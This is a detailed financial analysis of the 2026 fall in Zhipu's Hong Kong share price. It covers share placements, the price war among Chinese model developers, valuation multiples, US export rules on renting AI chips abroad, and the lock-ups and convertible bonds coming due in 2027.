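The sales of new shares had little immediate effect on the price. When the press reported on 24 June that Zhipu was considering one, the price rose 0.2%, according to 星岛头条's *恒指反弹75点结束五连跌 腾讯中芯领涨 专家指继续弱势｜港股收市* (2026). Two days later it fell by more than 15% during trading, according to 第一财经's *智谱跌超15% 股价跌破2000港元* (2026), so some investors may have reacted late. But the price rose at the time of the July sale, and the September sale had had no visible effect by the 21st. The discounts on both sales together cost existing holders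 about 1% of the value of their shares, less than a hundredth of the fall.

New shares and expiring lock-ups could also have lowered the price gradually, by giving pessimists more stock to sell or borrow. The free float grew from 17.4 million shares in June to about 85 million in September, but it did so in steps, on 8 July, 13 July and 16 September. The price made 39% of its total fall before the first step and another quarter between 1 and 11 September, when the float did not change. A larger float may have made it harder for the price to recover, but something else must have started each fall.

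Moonshot's Kimi K3 can account for at most 21% of the fall, even if it caused the entire drop on 17 July. The half-year results can account for about 5% of the fall, the decline from HK$1,195 to about HK$1,100 in the first four days of September. Part of that decline probably happened because index funds had finished buying.

The price war could explain more of the fall, at most 37%. Zhipu's shares fell from about HK$1,100 on 4 September to HK$793 on 11 September, the week DeepSeek announced its price cuts. That drop was 21% of the total fall. The drop on 22 September, when Xiaomi released its models, adds 4%, and the decline after the American price cuts adds 12%.

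The real figure must be lower, because other news came out each time prices were cut. US agencies accused Zhipu of distillation in the same week that DeepSeek cut its prices. On 10 September, the day DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, Zhipu lost more than 10%, MiniMax more than 8% and the Hang Seng Tech Index 2%, according to 第一财经's *港股收盘｜恒指跌1.27% 智谱跌超10%* (2026). Anthropic published its report the same day. 香港商報 also mentioned calls by three leading AI companies to slow development. One came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who on 12 September also proposed banning sales of advanced chips to China, 經濟通 reported.

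The US accusation explains a fall of at most about 21%, because DeepSeek may also have contributed to that week's losses, and the shares had begun falling a week before either. The ZCode affair had no measurable effect up to 21 September, though it may have worsened the fall on the 23rd.

In an article on 25 September, 冯轶 attributed the fall since DeepSeek's announcement to the price war. That explanation is reasonable for those weeks, though incomplete. It does not explain the whole fall of almost 80%, because Zhipu's shares had already lost 60% of their peak price by the end of August.

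### MiniMax and the wider market

Comparing Zhipu with MiniMax and the Hang Seng Tech Index gives a rough idea of how much of the fall came from the market, from investors' view of Chinese model developers, and from Zhipu itself. The table uses closing prices, so it leaves out the 13% of the fall that happened on the peak day.

| | 22 June | 25 September | Change | Logarithm of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
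| Hang Seng Tech Index | 4,549 | 4,311 | −5.2% | 0.054 |
| MiniMax (HK$) | 616.50 | 275 | −55% | 0.807 |
| Zhipu (HK$) | 2,410 | 633.50 | −74% | 1.336 |

The June index figure comes from 东方财富网's *6月22日港股收盘* (2026) and the September one from The Standard's *Hong Kong shares end lower amid Mid-Autumn Festival*.

If the index represents the market, the market accounts for 0.054 of Zhipu's fall of 1.336, or 4%. MiniMax fell by 0.753 more than the index. That difference, 56% of Zhipu's fall, would be the part common to model developers. The remaining 40% would be specific to Zhipu.

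The market's part in the fall is small. *8月行情收官！港股市场窄幅震荡，MiniMax突然拉升收盘涨超16%* (曾, 2026) puts the index at 4,620 points on 31 August, which is 1.5% higher than on 22 June. By then Zhipu had lost half its value since the June close. The 4% estimate is probably too low, though, because Zhipu's shares usually move much more than the index. If they normally fall three times as far, the market's part is 12%. Large companies such as Tencent and Alibaba also dominate the index, so it would not reflect a sell-off confined to AI shares.

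Interest rates, which worried the whole market in September, can explain only a little of the fall. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5.1% on the 24th. Higher yields lead investors to demand higher returns from risky shares, which hurts companies whose profits lie far in the future. But raising the required return from 12% to 13% a year lowers the present value of money due in five years by only 4%.

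MiniMax is an imperfect stand-in for Chinese model developers. Its lock-up released 45% of its shares on 9 July, the same week it sold new ones, so some of the 56% reflects its own problems. The two companies' share prices also affect each other. MiniMax fell 6.5% on 14 September after Zhipu had announced a capital raising, so part of the effect of a Zhipu event is counted as a cause common to both. With only one comparable company, nobody can correct for this.

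The comparison also depends on the dates chosen. MiniMax fell 86% from its high of HK$1,330 on 18 March to its low of HK$186.20 on 27 July, according to 香港商報. That is more than Zhipu lost from peak to low. It happened before the September price cuts, the US advisory and the convertible bonds, so a listed Chinese model developer's shares could evidently fall 80% without any of these.

Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices diverged after July. On 25 September MiniMax was 48% above its July low, while Zhipu was 32% below its own. MiniMax joined Stock Connect in August and attracted many mainland buyers, but this explains only part of the difference, because most of the later gap opened within a few days. From 11 to 25 September MiniMax rose about 2% while Zhipu fell 20%, and Zhipu's entire loss came after the 21st. This is the best evidence that the American price cuts, or fear of the data regulator,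 hurt Zhipu in particular.

### What HK$300 billion meant as a multiple of sales

When a company makes no profit, investors often judge its price by dividing its market value by its annual revenue. A multiple of 50 means buying the company would cost fifty years of its current sales. The table shows this multiple for Zhipu at its highest and lowest share prices, with currencies converted at 6.72 yuan and HK$7.84 to the US dollar.

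| Measure of sales | Amount | Multiple at HK$2,980 | Multiple at HK$610.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | 724 million yuan | 1,572 | 352 |
| First-half 2026 revenue, doubled | 1.91 billion yuan | 597 | 134 |
| Revenue forecast for 2026 | 5 billion yuan | 228 | 51 |
| ARR in July | US$1 billion | 169 | 38 |
| ARR in August | US$1.6 billion | 106 | 24 |
| Zhipu's ARR target for December | US$3 billion | 56 | 13 |

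The forecast of 5 billion yuan comes from a JPMorgan note cited in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). It is slightly above the average of 4.45 billion reported elsewhere.

A valuation of HK$298 billion looks absurd at 352 times 2025 revenue, but almost ordinary for a fast-growing company at 13 times ARR. The 2025 figure is certain but out of date, since Zhipu had more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The ARR figures are more recent but less reliable, because they count orders. Doubling first-half revenue is a compromise, since it uses published accounts but misses the growth since June.

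When the shares peaked at HK$2,980, the latest ARR Zhipu had published was about US$250 million, for March, and the company was worth 678 times that. By 25 September investors had the August figure, and the company was worth 24 times that. ARR had grown more than sixfold from March to August, while the company's market value had fallen by more than three quarters from its peak.

Jefferies used a similar measure in June, when it called the shares far too expensive. Zhipu was then aiming for an ARR of US$1 billion by the end of 2026, and the bank calculated that the company traded at 94 times that target, compared with about 18 times for Anthropic, according to 經濟通. By September the share price had fallen by more than 60% and the target had tripled. Zhipu's multiple was then 13, lower than Jefferies' June figure for Anthropic, assuming Zhipu could meet its new target.

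Zhipu's price-to-sales multiple had also fallen back close to its level at the listing. At the January offer price, the company was worth about 115 times its annualised revenue, calculated by doubling its revenue for the first half of 2025. In September it was worth 134 times its annualised revenue, calculated the same way for the first half of 2026. Its market value had grown 5.8-fold since the listing, slightly more than the fivefold growth in its half-year revenue. On this measure, the fall had removed the extra amount that investors had been willing to pay for each yuan of sales, but the September price still reflected all of Zhipu's growth since January.

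### The revenue and profit that would justify the price

Whether a price is reasonable depends on future profits, which a multiple doesn't show. Suppose an investor buys at HK$610.50, wants a return of 12% a year, and expects the market to value Zhipu at 25 times its annual profit in 2031. Suppose also that Zhipu pays no dividends and issues no more shares.

The market value of HK$298 billion is about 255 billion yuan. Growing at 12% a year, it would have to reach 450 billion yuan after five years:

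255 × 1.12⁵ = 450

At a valuation of 25 times annual profit, Zhipu would need to earn 18 billion yuan a year. The revenue this requires depends on the net margin, the share of revenue left after all costs. The growth rates in the next table start from revenue of 5 billion yuan in 2026.

| Net margin in 2031 | Revenue needed at HK$610.50 (billion yuan) | Growth a year | Revenue needed at HK$2,980 (billion yuan) | Growth a year |
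|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 105% | 803 | 176% |
| 20% | 90 | 78% | 401 | 140% |
| 30% | 60 | 64% | 268 | 122% |

With a net margin of 20%, Zhipu would need annual revenue of 90 billion yuan, or about US$13 billion, within five years to justify the September low, and US$60 billion to justify the peak of HK$2,980. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed US$65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to The Standard. Buyers at the peak needed Zhipu to become almost as large as Anthropic already was, while those at the low needed it to become a fifth as large.

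The table also shows how the shares could fall so far without a disaster at the company. An investor who cut their forecast of revenue growth over five years from 140% a year to 78% a year, which is still very fast, would value the shares 78% lower, about as large a fall as the market's.

The 20% net margin is the harder condition to meet. Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was only 26.4% in the first half, so a 20% net margin would have left about 6% of revenue for research, sales and administration. If Zhipu reached its goal of a 50% gross margin, it could spend 30% of revenue on these, before tax. On sales of 90 billion yuan, that would be 27 billion yuan, about six times its current annual research spending. This looks feasible for a company of that size, but only if token prices stop falling faster than costs.

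Other assumptions matter less. Requiring a return of 15% instead of 12% raises the revenue needed at a 20% margin from 90 to 103 billion yuan. If the required return stays at 12% but Zhipu's share count grows by a quarter over five years, it needs about 112 billion. The share count had grown by more than 9% in three months, so further sales were likely. After the September raising, Zhipu held roughly HK$36 billion more in cash than it owed on the bonds, but it planned to spend the money by mid-2028.

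The starting point makes a bigger difference. If Zhipu met its ARR target of US$3 billion in December and customers paid that much over the following year, its 2027 revenue would be about 20 billion yuan. It could then reach 90 billion yuan in 2031 by growing about 45% a year. The shares would therefore have looked cheap in September to someone who trusted the target, but not to someone who trusted only the accounts.

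### Analysts' views in September

Optimists relied on growth. JPMorgan's target price of HK$1,700, published in late August, was 2.8 times the September low. With the assumptions above and a 20% margin, that target requires revenue of about 250 billion yuan in 2031. The fund manager HSBC Jintrust set no target but, according to 东方财富网, wrote on 23 September that model developers' revenue would clearly keep growing fast despite their volatile shares. Zhipu's half-year results support the optimists on revenue but much less on profit.

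溫傑, the analyst who had defended the September capital raising, pointed out on the 14th that even if the shares halved again, they would still have done well since the listing. He advised using only call warrants. A warrant position cost HK$2,000 or HK$3,000, whereas the smallest share purchase, 100 shares, cost more than HK$70,000. He also saw a danger in MiniMax's popularity with mainland investors, because most of those who had bought since August were losing money and might all sell at once.

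However, analysts at Bloomberg thought Zhipu's loss could grow in 2026, and Goldman Sachs expected more competition in coding and falling prices for cheap models. Revenue could still grow fast under both forecasts, but they suggest a risk of lower profit margins. At a margin of 10% instead of 20%, Zhipu would need twice the revenue to justify the same share price.

Jefferies' June objection to the valuation was much weaker now that the shares traded at 13 times the year-end ARR target instead of 94. Jefferies had also doubted that Zhipu could keep its technical lead with so few advanced chips, and Moonshot's release of K3 proved it right within a month. GLM-5.3 caught up in August but had fallen behind again by 22 September.

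## October to early December 2026: a further fall and a partial recovery

By 17 November Zhipu's shares had fallen to about HK$350, 45% below their close on 25 September. About two thirds of that loss came in less than a week, when Nvidia's chief executive resigned and the US government moved to stop Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. The shares closed at HK$379.20 on 1 December, which valued Zhipu at HK$185 billion. On the morning of 4 December they were up 20% at one point.

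| Date | Price (HK$) | Change in the day | News at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 633.50 (close) | down 0.8% | – |
| 15 October | – | down more than 10% | MiniMax also down more than 10% |
| 11 November | about 525 (close) | – | Last close before the sharp fall |
| 17 November | about 350 | down as much as 6.8% | US rule on renting chips |
| 30 November | 358 (close) | – | Mainland investors buying |
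| 1 December | 379.20 (close) | up 5.9% | "Buy" rating; selection for an index |
| 2 December | about 357 (close) | down almost 6% | Newly listed AI shares falling |
| 3 December | about 368 (close) | up 3.0% | Early praise for MiniMax's M4 |
| 4 December | about 441 (morning) | up 20% | Release of M4 |

The mid-November prices are estimates. 黃's *智譜從暴漲近20倍到暴跌85%* relays a Bloomberg report that the shares were more than 85% below their June high and about 200% above their listing price. A price of about HK$350 fits both figures if Bloomberg measured from the highest close, HK$2,410. At that price, the fall from HK$2,980 was 88%. Bloomberg also reported that Zhipu and MiniMax had each lost about a third of their value since the close on 11 November, which implies that Zhipu closed near HK$525 that day.

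Reuters figures in The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* show a smaller loss for Zhipu of 22% over the two weeks to about 20 November, and a loss of 34% for MiniMax. Either Zhipu's shares had recovered a little by then or the two weeks began at a lower price. Any recovery was brief, because the closes on 30 November and 2 December were within about HK$10 of the estimated low.

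The October fall is harder to explain. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax both fell more than 10% on 15 October, according to a National Business Daily report linked in the newspaper's later article *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026), so the cause was probably not specific to Zhipu.

### How Chinese developers rented chips abroad

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, accusing the company of helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. Anyone sending goods, software or technology covered by US export rules to a company on the list needs a licence.

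Other US rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China. On 31 May 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that these rules also cover their foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

Chinese developers could avoid these restrictions by renting chips. A data centre company in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips, keep them in Malaysia and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

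Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this mainly to data centres serving Chinese customers, though some of the chips were probably smuggled into China.

### What the November rule covers

BIS released its rule on renting on 16 November and published it on the 19th, when it took effect. According to the agency's notice, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

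A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to customers from Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is:

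1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The limit therefore equals about 750 H100s, or 222 of the newer B300s. BIS adds together data centres that share work, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between two buildings.

The rule also affects chips that are already abroad. Data centres that were giving Chinese companies more than the permitted amount have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). That period ends on 17 February 2027. BIS will decide each case separately. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, but not if they include generative models, so the exemption does not help Zhipu.

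Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the recipient belongs to a US company that meets reporting requirements. BIS considers the risk of smuggling higher in these five countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A supplier must be able to show that the data centre has checked who owns its customers. If the centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will normally assume that the supplier knew about the Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that the limit also covers computing power sold through intermediaries.

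BIS also now says that its 2023 rules already prohibited some of this renting, where a Chinese company was a data centre's main user, so some providers may drop Chinese customers before February to avoid penalties. The new limit doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, but American providers might still turn Zhipu away because it is on the Entity List.

### Why a tighter supply slows training and raises costs

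Training a large model means running a very large calculation on chips that constantly exchange results. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter in use and each token of training text. Suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations

If an H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 750 of them would need about nine months to train the model, while 7,500 would need four weeks. During those nine months, rivals of a developer limited to 750 chips might release several new models. The developer would also have little capacity left for the smaller experiments needed to find out which designs are worth training.

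Answering customers' requests is easier to spread across many small data centres than training, because one request doesn't depend on another. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint therefore expected the US measures to affect training much more than day-to-day use. He also thought Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek would suffer more than Alibaba and Tencent, The News International reported. Executives at both Alibaba and Tencent said the restrictions would tighten their supply of computing power, but they disagreed about the near-term effect.

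Developers that can no longer rent chips abroad will compete for those in China, which is likely to raise rental prices there. If the direct costs of Zhipu's API business rose by 10% from their first-half level and it charged customers the same prices, its gross margin would fall from 24.6% to 17.1%, and a rise of a third would eliminate the margin.

How much the rule hurts Zhipu depends partly on how much computing capacity it was renting abroad. Deutsche Bank analysts thought the company relied relatively little on foreign computing power, according to 东方财富网. Zhipu had already moved all use of GLM-5.3-Flash to Chinese chips in August. Even so, it would have to pay more for capacity in China if other developers bid up the price.

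### Separating the rule from the wider fall in AI shares

Most of the November fall came before investors in Hong Kong could react to the rule. If Zhipu's shares lost a third of their value between 11 and 17 November, and at most 6.8% on the 17th, they had already lost about 28% by the close on Monday the 16th. On the logarithmic measure used for the earlier fall, the 17th accounts for no more than about 17% of the total loss over those days.

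The rule's full effect may have been larger. WilmerHale dates the rule to Sunday 15 November, in which case Monday's selling could also have been a response to it. Lawyers had long expected such a rule, so some investors may have sold in advance.

In the other main event, Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive amid a scandal. Nvidia also suspended some chip shipments to China. The resignation unsettled investors in AI companies everywhere, but it mattered more in China because Huang had argued for continued sales there. Some of the selling attributed to Nvidia therefore also reflected concern about chip supply, so the effect of the rule cannot be isolated.

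The table shows how much of Zhipu's decline other companies shared over a longer period. It runs from the close on 25 September to the day before MiniMax's M4 moved the shares sharply. The index's December close comes from Leung (2026), in The Standard.

| | 25 September | 3 December | Change | Logarithm of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang Seng Tech Index | 4,311 | 3,517 | −18% | 0.204 |
| MiniMax (HK$) | 275 | 132.60 | −52% | 0.729 |
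| Zhipu (HK$) | 633.50 | about 368 | −42% | 0.543 |

The index's fall was 37% as large as Zhipu's, compared with 4% between June and September. MiniMax lost more than Zhipu, even after rising 19% on 3 December. In September Zhipu had done much worse than MiniMax, which suggested causes specific to Zhipu. The market and the general view of Chinese model developers are enough to explain Zhipu's decline after that.

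### What record short interest shows

By 17 November short sellers had borrowed and sold a record 9.9% of Zhipu's free float, according to S&P Global figures cited by 黃. The free float was about 85 million shares after the September placement, so short positions came to about 8.4 million shares, up from fewer than 700,000 in June and about 3.8 million in August.

The larger float made this possible, because pessimists had far more shares to borrow than in June.

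Some of the record short position, 9.9% of the float, may have been hedging by buyers of the September convertible bonds, who had reason to sell shares short whatever they thought of the company. The bonds convert into 26.4 million shares. If their holders had sold short only a fifth of that number, they would account for 5.3 million of the 8.4 million shares sold short.

The figure also doesn't show whether short sellers caused the fall or joined it late. Either way, they would eventually have to buy back about 8.4 million shares, so a short squeeze could have contributed to the jump on 4 December.

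### GLM-5.4, Deutsche Bank and an index

Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and made it available to all Coding Plan subscribers. It has about 750 billion parameters, almost the same number as GLM-5.3, but Zhipu said it was as capable as models with 2 to 3 trillion. The company attributed this to a design called a Loop Transformer.

An ordinary language model passes text once through a series of layers, each with its own parameters. A looped model passes it through some of those layers again. For example, a model with 80 layers that repeats 40 of them once runs 120 layers of computation but stores the parameters of 80. The extra steps can help with problems that require several stages of reasoning.

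Looping suits a company that depends on Chinese chips, whose weak point is memory, because it improves the model without using more memory for parameters. But each token takes more computation, 50% more in this example. Zhipu charges the same for GLM-5.4 as for GLM-5.3, so its margin would fall unless it cut costs elsewhere. The company also said its next model would be much larger, which suggests that it does not see looping as a complete substitute for size.

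Deutsche Bank began covering Zhipu with a "buy" rating around the end of November. It argued that demand for AI was still at an early stage, and that cheaper and better models would make more uses worthwhile. It also expected weaker developers to disappear and the leaders to gain customers. The bank acknowledged that the shortage of foreign chips might delay larger models and higher margins, but thought better Chinese chips and more efficient models would gradually ease the problem.

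Optimists also had a better argument at this price. At HK$379.20, Zhipu was worth about 8 times its target for annual recurring revenue in December, down from 13 times at the September low. That multiple still depended on Zhipu meeting the target.

The shares rose as much as 10.7% on 1 December and closed up 5.86%. Hang Seng Indexes had also selected Zhipu and MiniMax for the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index, which covers large mainland companies listed in Hong Kong. Zhipu's expected weight was 0.32%, according to *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), an article on the German website AktienCheck.

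At that weight, funds tracking the index would have to buy HK$320 million of Zhipu's shares for every HK$100 billion they managed. Mainland investors had bought HK$430 million more than they sold on 30 November alone, so the selection probably mattered less than the general improvement in mood. That improvement was brief, since the shares lost all of their 30 November gain on 2 December.

### MiniMax's M4 and the limits of Chinese chips

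MiniMax released M4 on the night of 3 December. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token, and MiniMax designed it to run on chips from Huawei and from Alibaba's T-Head. The next morning MiniMax's shares rose as much as 47.7%, and Zhipu's were up 20% shortly after ten o'clock. MiniMax's shares lost much of their gain by the close but ended the day more than 10% higher, while the Hang Seng Index fell, according to *MiniMax Aktie mit Kursexplosion* (2026).

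In July Zhipu's shares had fallen 28% in a day after a rival, Moonshot, released a better model. M4 was also a competitor, and its output cost US$3.10 per million tokens outside China, 26% less than that of Zhipu's flagship, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *MiniMax发布新模型M4 股价大涨超35%*. The difference is larger on a long coding job. The 40-request job that costs 10.20 yuan on GLM-5.4 would cost 2.77 yuan at M4's prices in China, 73% less.

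Zhipu's shares probably rose anyway because investors were now more worried about chips than about rivals. MiniMax said M4 on Huawei's Ascend 950DT could process three times as many tokens as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, with both answering each user at 100 tokens a second. The Standard's *MiniMax jumps fourfold on 'most intelligent model', M4 debut* reports that the Huawei chip has about half the memory of Nvidia's and 13% of its computing power, though the headline greatly exaggerates the rise in MiniMax's shares.

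MiniMax's comparison involves two different models as well as two different chips, so it doesn't show that Huawei's chip is faster. M4 needs a quarter as much memory for stored text as MiniMax's previous model, and would presumably also run well on Nvidia's chips. But the result suggests that a Chinese developer can serve a very large model economically without Nvidia.

MiniMax did not train M4 entirely on Chinese chips, according to am730's *MiniMax推新AI模型 股價曾飆升逾四成半* (2026). The US rule harms training most, so M4 is weak evidence that Chinese developers can keep up after losing access to foreign chips.

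Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence called M4 another step towards technological independence for China. But he expected the best American models to increase their lead in 2027, and thought the chip shortage might force smaller developers such as MiniMax out of the competition. Shah thought China was unlikely to close the gap before 2028 and might not do so before 2030.

Xiao Lei, the secretary to Zhipu's board, was much more hopeful. He said on 27 November that Chinese models would break through within 24 months and might overtake foreign ones, according to etnet's *智譜(02513):中國大模型相對美國機會更多，於未來兩年突圍* (2026). Xiao has an obvious interest in saying so. Lea and Deutsche Bank both thought weaker developers might drop out, and Deutsche Bank considered Zhipu better placed than its rivals.

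### January 2027: 178 million more shares

In January 2027 the twelve-month lock-up ends for 178.3 million H shares held by founders and early investors. These shares were worth HK$67.6 billion at the 1 December price. The free float would then triple, from about 85 million shares to 263 million.

The early investors have reason to sell. Most probably paid less than the January 2026 offer price of HK$116.20, so even after the fall they have more than tripled their money. Venture capital funds also eventually have to return cash to their own investors. If holders sold 5% of these shares, they would need buyers for HK$3.4 billion of stock, which is about eight days of mainland buying at the rate of 30 November.

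The closest precedent is MiniMax, whose shares fell nearly 18% on 9 July, when 45% of them came out of lock-up. The shares released at Zhipu will make up 37% of the company. But MiniMax was also selling new shares that week, and its price was much higher relative to its sales. Investors in Zhipu have known the date for a year, and short sellers can now act on it more easily than before the July release, so the price may already reflect some of the expected selling.

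### September 2027: a debt of HK$23.5 billion

Zhipu's convertible bonds fall due in September 2027. Bondholders can convert them into 26.4 million shares at HK$892.50 each, which was 2.35 times the closing price on 1 December. At that day's closing price, the shares were worth HK$10.0 billion, or 43% of the HK$23.5 billion that Zhipu owes. Bondholders will want cash unless the share price rises by at least 135%.

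The fall in the share price has made Zhipu's debt much larger relative to its market value, equal to about 8% at the September low and 13% on 1 December. If Zhipu follows its spending plan, it will have slightly less cash than it owes when the bonds fall due. Its planned Shanghai listing could make up the difference, though a low share price in Hong Kong would probably reduce what investors in Shanghai will pay.

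Selling more shares in Hong Kong would substantially dilute existing shareholders. At a 10% discount to HK$379.20, Zhipu would have to issue 69 million shares to raise HK$23.5 billion, more than two and a half times as many as bondholders would receive by converting their bonds. An investor who owned 1% of the company before the sale would own 0.88% afterwards.

Shareholders would also have to approve it. *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* dates their approval for the bonds to 22 June, when they gave the board permission to issue up to 89.2 million shares. The two placements used 41.7 million of these, and the bonds may require another 26.4 million. That leaves about 21 million, which would have raised at most HK$8 billion at the 1 December price.
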